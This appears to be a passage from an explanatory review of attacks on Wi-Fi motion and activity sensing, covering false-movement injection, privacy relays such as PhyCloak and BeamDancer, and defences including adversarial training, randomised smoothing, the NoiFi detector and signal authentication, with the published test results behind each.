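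Even without an adjustment, constant false movement could hide a real intrusion. WiFi Motion sends one notification when movement begins and can't send another until two minutes after the movement stops. If false movement started before a burglar arrived and continued until they left, the customer might get only the first notification and assume a pet caused it. This follows from Comcast's description, but neither Kortz and colleagues nor the RIStealth researchers tested it on the product.

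A burglar has simpler ways to avoid detection than attacking the radio signal. Comcast warns that the system doesn't report movement outside the ovals and can miss movement if a device is asleep or the router is offline. Cutting the power would be easier than carrying a metasurface through the house, as RIStealth requires. A signal attack would make more sense against a professionally monitored alarm if the monitoring company sends someone when the power is cut.

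A false detection could also matter later. Customers can see the past seven days of detected movement in the app, and Comcast says it may disclose information from WiFi Motion in connection with a police investigation, a court order or a dispute involving the company. A false entry could suggest that somebody was at home when the house was empty. Such an entry should be weak evidence, because the system can't identify the person and, as Circuit Magazine reports, may not always distinguish a small pet from a child of similar size.

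### Has anyone done it, and would anyone notice?

The attacks in the earlier sections all took place in experiments. The researchers built the victim's system themselves, rebuilt it from a published design or used their own recordings, and none targeted WiFi Motion. Kortz and colleagues call false vital signs and false intruder alarms "a realistic concern", but they base this on the openness of radio and on earlier experiments, not on a known incident. The experiments cannot show whether anyone has used such an attack against a real household.

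A lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. An attack that hides a movement produces no alert, so the customer has nothing to report. If a burglary follows, the victim may blame the sensor's placement. Comcast encourages customers to test their coverage from time to time and does not guarantee that the system will work, so customers already expect that it may miss an intruder.

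An attacker who fakes movement triggers an alert, but pets, neighbours and ordinary radio fluctuations can trigger one too. The Comcast executive quoted by TechSpot acknowledged "irregularities" in early versions of Wi-Fi sensing. A customer who comes home to find nothing missing is more likely to lower the system's sensitivity than to suspect an attack.

To investigate further, someone would need the CSI from the time of the alert, because an app that shows only a time and a device name can't show whether a cat or a metasurface caused the alert. The manufacturer could keep the CSI for a few days, but that would create a detailed record of people's movements, which many customers would have good reason to refuse.

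### False data that protects people

People may also want to falsify the signal to avoid being sensed. Gizmodo mentions research from Germany in which a system identified people from beamforming data with 99.5% accuracy. A customer who distrusts WiFi Motion can leave it off, but can't switch off an eavesdropper's receiver in the next flat. GRAW, IRShield and RF-Protect are designed to mislead such eavesdroppers, as described earlier, and other researchers have tried relays, beams and reference symbols.

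PhyCloak is mainly meant for protection, though it can also forge gestures. Its relay retransmits the Wi-Fi signal, randomly changing the strength, delay and Doppler shift about every tenth of a second. It tries to make these changes between packets, because a receiver can still decode a packet if the channel stays stable while it arrives. In the tests, the relay increased the average data rate.

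Without PhyCloak, an eavesdropper's recogniser identified five gestures with 93% accuracy. When PhyCloak's relay had a clear view of both the transmitter and the eavesdropper, accuracy fell to 20%, which is no better than guessing. When obstacles blocked both paths, accuracy fell only to 65%.

Protection also depended on the distance between the eavesdropper and the relay. Qiao and colleagues placed both equally far from the transmitter and varied the gap between them. Protection was almost perfect when the gap was less than 0.8 times their distance from the transmitter, but failed completely when it was more than 1.7 times that distance. A resident who doesn't know where the eavesdropper is can't choose the best position for the relay.

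*Physical-Layer Privacy via Randomized Beamforming Against Adversarial Wi-Fi Sensing* (Cominelli, Shahcheraghi and colleagues, 2024) describes BeamDancer, a system that doesn't need the extra relay. It adds random values to the angles in a phone's BFI, so the router keeps changing the beam it aims at the phone. An eavesdropper sees the CSI change but can't easily tell whether the person or the beam has moved.

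The researchers tested this with ordinary routers and a smartphone whose firmware they had modified, showing that a device can falsify BFI without special radio hardware. This gives the attack a practical advantage over GRAW, which requires access to the preamble that ordinary Wi-Fi chips don't offer.

They placed four eavesdroppers in a room of about 46 square metres and trained a neural network for each to recognise which of eight places a person was standing in. With fully random angles, the networks could only guess. Random changes over 10% of each angle's range had no noticeable effect. The cost for ordinary data depended on where the phone was:

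| Place | Packets received, no randomisation | Half the range | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Classroom | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Corridor, clear view | 99.8% | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Corridor, behind pillars | 94.2% | 84.8% | 67.9% |

Full randomisation reduces the signal at the phone by about 4 dB, to 40% of its power, because the router no longer aims the beam properly. This matters little on a strong link, but a phone behind two concrete pillars lost nearly a third of its packets. Cominelli and colleagues had switched off automatic retransmission to count the losses. Normally the lost packets would be sent again, so a user would notice a slower connection before missing data.

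BeamDancer hasn't been shown to hide gestures, but Cominelli and colleagues tested speed estimation, which is closer to gesture recognition than finding a person's position is. When someone walked across the room at 0.5 or 2 m/s, the estimates were fairly accurate only if the beam stayed fixed. Even normal beamforming made them inaccurate, because the router adjusted its beam as the person moved. A home sensor that uses beamformed packets could have the same problem without any attack.

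The filter proposed by Shankar and Chakraborty left an eavesdropper with 17% accuracy among 100 positions, compared with 1% for guessing. But the median error was about 7 m in a space of 13.5 by 11 m, where two random points are on average 6.4 m apart, so the eavesdropper's wrong estimates were often useless.

The paper calls the method black-box because it doesn't use the weights of the eavesdropper's model, but it does use the model's output probabilities to search for a good perturbation. A real eavesdropper would be unlikely to share those, so the resident would have to rely on a surrogate model. How much the method degrades the connection is also uncertain, since the paper gives the median change in signal-to-noise ratio as less than 1 dB in one place and 1.8 dB in another.

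Wang, Feng and colleagues studied activity recognition directly in *Security Enhancement of CSI-based Wireless Sensing via Generative AI*. They multiplied the reference symbols by a "guarding signal" meant to cancel the changes caused by a moving person. If movement makes the amplitude swing between 0.9 and 1.1, multiplying it by 1/0.9 at its lowest and 1/1.1 at its highest would bring it to 1 at both points.

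The router can't predict how the person will move, so it can't calculate the exact values. Wang and colleagues instead combine signals derived from recordings of falling, running, walking and sitting down. They then train a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into new examples, on these combinations. The resulting signal cancels some of the real variation and adds false variation.

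The researchers tested three recognisers on waving, walking, squatting, sitting and falling. The guarding signal reduced their accuracy by 72% to 81% in relative terms. One recogniser identified the five activities in 16% to 27% of cases, and its average of 20% is what guessing would achieve.

A better-informed eavesdropper might undo the protection. At any moment, the guarding signal multiplies every subcarrier by the same factor, so the ratios between subcarriers don't change. If two subcarriers have true amplitudes of 0.9 and 1.2 and the factor is 2, the eavesdropper measures 1.8 and 2.4, and the ratio is still 0.75. Movement does change this ratio because it affects the subcarriers differently, so a recogniser trained on ratios could still work. Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether it would, because two of their recognisers used only amplitude and the third used amplitude and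 phase.

### When the resident wants one of the sensors

Someone who depends on a fall detector may also want to hide their movements from a neighbour's receiver. Both devices use the same radio signal to detect movement in the room, so a change that misleads one can easily mislead the other.

PhyCloak solves this problem for a sensor built into the relay. The relay removes its own transmission from the signal it receives, and the built-in sensor can use the cleaned signal. The sensor's accuracy was 87% to 91% with the protection running and 91% to 93% without it. With a conventional method of removing the relay's transmission, accuracy dropped to about 20%. A separate fall detector across the room cannot access the cleaned signal and would be exposed to the same distortion as the eavesdropper.

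Wang and colleagues give trusted receivers the same diffusion model and random seed as the transmitter, so that they can generate the guarding signal and divide by the correct reference symbols. This should restore the true CSI, but the evaluation measures only how badly untrusted recognisers perform. The fall detector's manufacturer would also have to support the scheme, and anyone who obtained the model and seed could remove the protection. An ordinary phone without the model and seed could have the same trouble decoding data as with any altered preamble.

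Shankar and Chakraborty's filter has no such exception. Their description includes legitimate devices that use CSI for sensing, and the filter multiplies the channel for those devices too. Their tests measure the quality of the data connection but not the accuracy of a sensor the resident wants to keep. A trusted device could divide out the filter's effect if the router shared it, much as RF-Protect identifies the false echoes for a trusted radar.

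BeamDancer's effect on a fall detector depends on which packets the detector uses. A detector that reads BFI would receive the random angles, and one that measures beamformed data packets would pick up the changing beam. An 802.11bf sensor might keep working because it uses empty packets, which BeamDancer doesn't randomise, but an eavesdropper could listen to the same packets. Cominelli and colleagues respond that a router could vary the combination of antennas it uses to send sounding packets, which would make them hard to use for accurate sensing. This would also interfere with the fall detector, unless the router sent it the combination in use.

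A relay that protects one household from unwanted sensing could also weaken a motion or fall detector in the next flat. PhyCloak, one such relay, still reduced recognition when obstacles blocked its signal. This could happen without malice, and the neighbours might never learn why their detector had become less reliable.

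## Which defences detect or withstand injected data?

Some defences train the recogniser on attacks it may face. Others check each recording for signs of an attack, or make the signal and the data harder to falsify.

### Training on attacked recordings

In adversarial training, the operator searches for the perturbation that does the most harm to each training recording, then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. For a network f with weights θ, the goal is

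min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that makes the loss L as large as possible. In the outer minimum, training adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small.

In the earlier two-feature example, changing each feature by 0.2 lowered the score of a push at (0.6, 0.8) from 0.4 to −0.2, changing the label to "pull". Suppose adversarial training shifts the weights from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.2. The unaltered push then scores 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44, and the worst change of the same size lowers it by only 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the label stays "push". But the new weights may separate the other pushes from the pulls less well than the old ones did.

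Finding the worst possible perturbation for a large neural network is impractical, so adversarial training uses the perturbations an attack algorithm finds. The network may then resist that algorithm but still fail against a better one.

*SecureSense* was an early attempt to improve on plain adversarial training for Wi-Fi. Its training method makes two altered copies of each recording, one with random noise and one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It then penalises the network if its predictions for the original and the two copies differ. The test covered six activities, including falls. At one FGSM strength, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 35.6% for an undefended network, while the defended network reached 98.5%. At the highest strength, the undefended network's accuracy was 4.5% and the defended network's was 80.3%.

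The only gradient attack tested was FGSM, which takes a single step and also generated the training examples. Later experiments with stronger attacks give reason to doubt that such results, though promising in 2022, show worst-case performance.

### What stronger attacks revealed

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two public datasets in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*. SignFi contains 276 sign-language signs, each recorded 20 times in a laboratory and 10 times in a home. From Widar, they used six gestures that three people each made 20 times in a classroom. All the attacks were digital.

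The white-box attacks used FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool, which moves the recording just across the nearest boundary it finds between two labels. On SignFi, the untargeted attacks succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases with a perturbation of only 0.05% of the signal's power. Random noise of the same power had no effect. In a targeted test on Widar, the attacker tried to get every gesture labelled as drawing an "O". PGD achieved this in about 78% of cases and FGSM in 21%, with slightly more power.

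Yin and colleagues computed universal perturbations on a surrogate model for the black-box attacks. A network trained in the home recognised only 9% of the laboratory recordings, and one trained in the laboratory recognised 7.8% of those from the home. The perturbations still transferred between the two places, with success rates of 89.0% and 94.8% at 2% of the signal's power. When the surrogate could also have a different architecture, the average success rate was 89.4%.

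These rates are far higher than those Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found when they transferred perturbations between networks. One possible reason is that SignFi has 276 labels. A recording is then likely to lie close to some wrong label, so an untargeted attack needs less precision than it does with five or six activities.

In the hardest setting, the attacker didn't know which gestures the system recognised. They eavesdropped with their own receiver, used software to group the recordings by similarity, and trained the surrogate to predict the group. The resulting perturbations succeeded in 80% of cases on Widar, but random noise succeeded in 40%, so part of this success came from simply disturbing the signal.

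As a defence, Yin and colleagues then trained some networks on FGSM examples and others on PGD examples, and attacked them again. The table gives the attack success rates at 0.05% of the signal's power. The last column is for randomised smoothing, their second defence.

| | No defence | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM attack | 61.4% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| PGD attack | 86.3–89.5% | 14.8% | 13.6% | 29.1% |
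| DeepFool attack | 91.2% | 74.9% | 45.6% | 13.8% |
| Accuracy without attack | 98.6% | 93.1% | 86.7% | 98.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM and, to a lesser degree, PGD, but DeepFool still succeeded in three out of four cases. An attacker can choose the method, so the highest success rate in each column is what matters. Yin and colleagues didn't retest SecureSense. Its penalty for inconsistent predictions may also help against DeepFool, but a defence tested only against FGSM could have the same weakness.

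The attack success rates also do not show how much the defence lowers accuracy. If these rates count only recordings that the network labelled correctly before the attack, accuracy under the most successful of the three attacks is about 9% without a defence, 23% after training on FGSM, 47% after training on PGD and 70% for the smoothed classifier.

Training on stronger perturbations doesn't necessarily help. When Yin and colleagues trained on PGD examples with five times the power, the network failed to learn the task. Its reported accuracy was 0.22%, below the 0.36% expected from guessing among 276 signs. When they kept the original power but used 16 PGD steps instead of four, accuracy without an attack was 16.4%.

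### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the recording many times, has the network label each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label y with the highest probability that f(x + η) = y

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The operator trains the network on noisy recordings first, so that it can still recognise the gestures. If the vote is too close, the classifier gives no label.

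The vote makes it harder to exploit a small region where the network misclassifies recordings. If a perturbation moves a recording just across a decision boundary, the added noise scatters the copies on both sides, and most may still receive the correct label. This could explain why smoothing worked better against DeepFool, which stops soon after crossing the boundary, than against PGD.

Smoothing is also much faster to train, taking about nine minutes based on the reported times, compared with three to four hours for adversarial training. It requires more computation after training, because the network has to label many copies of every recording.

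Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the noisy copies receive the winning label with probability p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B, no perturbation shorter than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is (σ/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 1.28σ. The guarantee holds for every attack method, including ones nobody has invented yet. In practice, the software estimates the probabilities from a sample, so a small chance of error remains.

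The radius is smaller than it may look, because it limits the length of the perturbation across the whole recording. With 200 time steps, 30 subcarriers and three antennas, a recording has 18,000 numbers. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of them has a length of about σ√18,000 = 134σ, so the guarantee covers only perturbations less than a hundredth as long as the noise. If the noise has half the power of the signal, the largest of these perturbations has about 0.005% of the signal's power.

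Yin and colleagues certified 70.1% of the recordings at this level, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The level is a tenth of the power of the attacks in the table, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them. It covers an amplitude change of about 0.7%, whereas the altered preambles in GRAW's live test changed the reference symbols by at least 40%. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because doubling the noise power began to hide the gestures and reduced the share of certified recordings to 48%.

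Adversarial training and smoothing each reduced the success rate of universal perturbations from the other room to around 2%. However, the attacker's surrogate had no defence, and one trained with the same defence as the target might have produced a better perturbation. Yin and colleagues also do not describe a white-box attack that took the vote into account, for instance by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies. They leave over-the-air attacks and the effects of filtering and feature extraction to future work.

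### Shuffling the noise

A defender can also try to detect the attack without changing the classifier. In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe NoiFi, a detector that relies on a property they call structural fragility. A computed perturbation works only if each change is in the right place, so shuffling the changes at random cancels most of their effects. Shuffling random noise makes little difference because its effect doesn't depend on such an arrangement.

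NoiFi uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean CSI from noisy CSI, and subtracts the reconstruction from the measured CSI. The remainder contains the noise and any perturbation. NoiFi makes five shuffled copies of this remainder and passes the original and the copies through most of the recogniser's own network, which turns each into 512 features. If the original's features are far from those of the copies, NoiFi reports an attack. The whole check takes about 10 milliseconds.

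Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on UT-HAR, a dataset of seven human activities, and on RoboFiSense, a dataset of eight robot-arm movements. They used FGSM, PGD, a similar iterative method called BIM, and universal perturbations, all in digital form. In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the perturbations on a smaller surrogate network. The table shows the share of attacks that NoiFi detected with the threshold set to keep false alarms below 1%.

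| Data and attacker | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities, white-box | 45% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Human activities, black-box | 45% | 90% | 84% | 100% |
| Robot arm, white-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm, black-box | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |

Shahriar and colleagues attribute the poor result for FGSM on human activities to the weakness of the attack, since some of its perturbations hardly affect the classifier. This can't be the whole explanation, because the white-box FGSM attack changed the label in 72% of cases. If that figure and the detection rate refer to the same recordings, at least 27% of the attempts fooled the classifier without triggering the detector. An older detector, MagNet, caught 98% of these FGSM attacks but only 3% of the PGD attacks.

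A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for a device that is always on. A recogniser that checked a new recording every two seconds would make 43,200 checks a day and raise up to 432 false alarms. The researchers generated only 100 perturbations per attack, which is too few to establish a much lower rate.

The false alarm rate depends on which harmless noise the detector is tested against. The main tests used the attack's own perturbation after shuffling, which should favour a detector that looks for the effect of shuffling. Shahriar and colleagues therefore also compared BIM attacks with random noise, isolated spikes and short bursts. When an attacked recording was paired with a harmless one, the detector gave the attacked recording the higher score in at least 97.9% of pairs. All this noise was artificial, and interference from a real ZigBee device or a neighbour's router could have more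 structure.

NoiFi was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works. This attacker searched for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the detector's score low, averaging over many random shuffles. The more weight the attacker put on avoiding detection, the less often the attack changed the label. The detector still separated the attacks from harmless noise almost perfectly.

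This test was much stronger than those of the defences above, but it covered only the human activities. The attacker also optimised the score of the perturbation itself, while NoiFi scores the remainder left by the autoencoder, so an attack that included the autoencoder might do better. Shahriar and colleagues left out trial-and-error search methods because these take too long for live data. That argument doesn't apply to an attacker who prepares a universal perturbation or a forged gesture in advance.

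NoiFi may fail to detect a forged movement. Its autoencoder learns to reconstruct genuine movement, so it may also reconstruct a convincing imitation from a relay or a metasurface as part of the clean signal. Little of the forgery would then be left for the detector to examine.

### Checking who made the gesture

A "spoofer" can also be a person who copies someone else's gesture. *Device-Free Secure Interaction with Hand Gestures in WiFi-enabled IoT Environment* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2020) addresses this threat with a system called SiWi. A user chooses a sequence of pushes, swings and waves as a kind of password. SiWi checks the sequence, then estimates the user's arm length, swing angle, push direction and timing from the CSI. An onlooker can learn the sequence but can't easily reproduce these details.

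Ten volunteers took part in the experiments. In the imitation test, three of them took turns as the legitimate user, and the other nine watched a video as often as they liked before copying the sequence. Zhao and colleagues report an equal error rate of about 15% for three gestures and 7.3% for six. This is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the real user.

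The reported 97% success in resisting spoofers is hard to reconcile with an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that about one impostor in 14 is accepted. An impostor who could try ten times, with the same independent chance each time, would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. A lock would therefore need a limit on failed attempts or a stricter threshold, which would reject the owner more often.

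Nobody injected a signal in this experiment, so it doesn't measure protection against false data injection. SiWi might reject a crude forgery such as WiAdv's, which would also have to match the owner's arm length. But a replay of the owner's gesture reflects the owner's arm length and timing. The method also doesn't help a fall detector, which has to react to anyone who falls.

### Protecting the data and the signal

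Cryptography most directly protects data in transit. If the receiver adds an authentication code to its measurements, the server that labels them can detect any later change, however small. The attacker then has to take over the receiver, so that it attaches valid codes to false measurements.

Encrypting BFI would prevent an eavesdropper from reading the channel reports, which Kortz and colleagues used to learn how a metasurface affects the victim's channel. Authentication would stop an attacker from replacing a report on its way to the access point. Neither would correct a report measured on a falsified channel, and an attacker could still learn about the channel from a hidden antenna. The case for encrypting BFI is based on how the protocol works, not on a test against injection.

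Unpredictable reference symbols would hinder an attacker who transmits over the preamble. Suppose the attacker sends a signal that would add 0.1 to the channel estimate if the reference symbol were +1. If the router secretly switches between +1 and −1, the laptop divides by the symbol the router sent, so the attacker's signal adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. The attacker can still make the estimate noisy but can't shape it into a chosen gesture.

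Keeping the router's symbols secret would not hinder a relay or a metasurface, which returns whatever symbols the router sends, or a compromised router, which knows the secret. Ordinary Wi-Fi devices need the standard symbols to decode their data, so secret ones would suit only packets meant for sensing. Wang and colleagues use a related idea in their guarding signal, which trusted receivers can regenerate from a shared seed, but they tested it against eavesdroppers, not injection.

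A receiver could detect an altered preamble by comparing the channel estimate it gives with one made from the packet's data. In the earlier example, a false preamble made a channel of 0.8 look like 1.0, but the data were unaltered. Decoding the packet reveals which data symbols the router sent, so the laptop can estimate the channel again from those and get 0.8. A router that filters the whole packet, as Shankar and Chakraborty propose for privacy, would escape this check because both estimates would be 1.0.

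When the CSI has gaps, software can report that too many measurements are missing instead of interpolating across them. But such gaps are also common without an attack, so a strict limit on them would make the system unusable much of the time.

### Several receivers and a second sensor

Using several receivers helps only if the software checks whether their measurements are consistent. Suppose three links respond to movement towards the north, the east and the north-east, and each metre per second in a link's direction causes a Doppler shift of 17 Hz. A hand moving north at 1 m/s produces shifts of 17, 0 and 12 Hz. A relay with one antenna produces 17 Hz on all three. The relay's shifts on the first two links match a hand moving north and east at 1 m/s each, which would cause a shift of 24 Hz on the third link rather than 17 Hz.

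Two links couldn't expose this forgery, because any pair of shifts fits some velocity. With the third link, the software can check whether all three shifts fit the same velocity, as a power grid's control centre checks its meter readings against one another. An attacker who can send a suitable signal to each receiver can pass this check too. The software must also allow for some mismatch, because a real body has many moving parts.

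Having more receivers isn't enough to protect a system from injected data, though it did weaken the RISiren attack. Widar3.0 calculates how well a velocity profile fits its six spectra, but it uses the result to choose the best profile, not to reject signals like WiAdv's.

SecureSense also provides some evidence from digital tests on a network that identified 12 people by their gait. Editing the data from all three antennas reduced an undefended network's accuracy from about 91% to 4.6%. Editing only one antenna's data at the same strength reduced accuracy to 49.5%, and editing a single subcarrier had almost no effect. The total perturbation was smaller in these partial attacks, which accounts for some of the difference.

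Adding a second type of sensor, such as an infrared motion detector or a pressure mat, can force an attacker to falsify more than the radio signal, depending on how the system combines the two sensors. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of real falls and their misses are independent. If the system raises an alarm when either sensor reports a fall, it detects 99.75% of real falls, and an attacker has to falsify both readings to hide a fall. But falsifying one reading is enough to cause a false alarm. If the system requires both sensors to report a fall, an attacker has to falsify both readings to cause a false alarm, but the system detects only about 90% of real falls even without an attack.

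A fall detector with two sensors should raise the alarm if either one does, while a door should open only if both sensors agree. These recommendations rest on probability arguments rather than attack tests, and they fail if both sensors report to a hub that the attacker controls.

The table matches the defences to the entry points and separates test results from arguments.

| Where false data enters | Defence | Basis |
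|---|---|---|
| Reflecting surface in the room | Several receivers; second sensor | Three receivers weakened RISiren; the second sensor is an argument |
| Nearby transmitter | Unpredictable reference symbols | Argument; doesn't cover relays |
| Relay | Consistency check across receivers | Argument; six receivers without such a check failed against WiAdv |
| Router's preamble | Comparison with the channel seen by the data | Argument; doesn't cover a filtered packet |
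| BFI report in transit | Encryption and authentication | Argument |
| Stored or streamed CSI | Authentication codes; adversarial training, smoothing or NoiFi | The last three tested on small digital perturbations |
| Training set | Supervised collection; label cleaning | Singha and colleagues tested label cleaning on radar |

A defence at one entry point can depend on another entry point being secure. Adversarial training, smoothing and NoiFi all start from clean recordings, so an attacker who has already poisoned the recordings can undermine these defences.

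### Why a perfect copy passes

A detector that receives only the CSI can't distinguish a genuine recording of someone waving from an attacker's exact copy, because both contain the same numbers. If forgeries instead vary in the same way as genuine recordings, a detector that rejects 1% of the genuine recordings will also reject 1% of the forgeries, whatever its design. A larger network or more training data can't improve on this, because the measurement contains no information about where it came from.

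The detector can do better with other information, such as a record of past measurements. Receiver noise is different every time, so two identical recordings of thousands of numbers would reveal that someone had replayed stored data. An attacker could avoid this by adding fresh noise, and a replay sent over the air picks up fresh noise at the receiver anyway.

The router could also choose at random which of its antennas sends each packet. A metasurface configured in advance for one antenna would then produce the wrong channel for the others. The attacker would have to find configurations that fit every antenna at once, which makes a replay less accurate.

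Real forgeries are rarely perfect, and averaging many measurements can reveal a small error if it stays constant. Suppose that whenever the supposed person pauses, the forged channel differs from that of the still room by a fifth of the receiver's typical noise. The error is almost undetectable in a single measurement, but averaging 100 measurements reduces the noise to a tenth, leaving the error twice as large as the noise. Errors that jump from packet to packet, as in some physical deepfakes, would average out, but a check for unnaturally abrupt changes might catch them.

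An attacker who knows about such a check can try to satisfy it, so its designers have to test it against attacks made to pass it. The check also has to accept unusual but genuine movement. If it is too strict, it may reject a real fall by someone who uses a walking frame because nobody in the training data moved that way.
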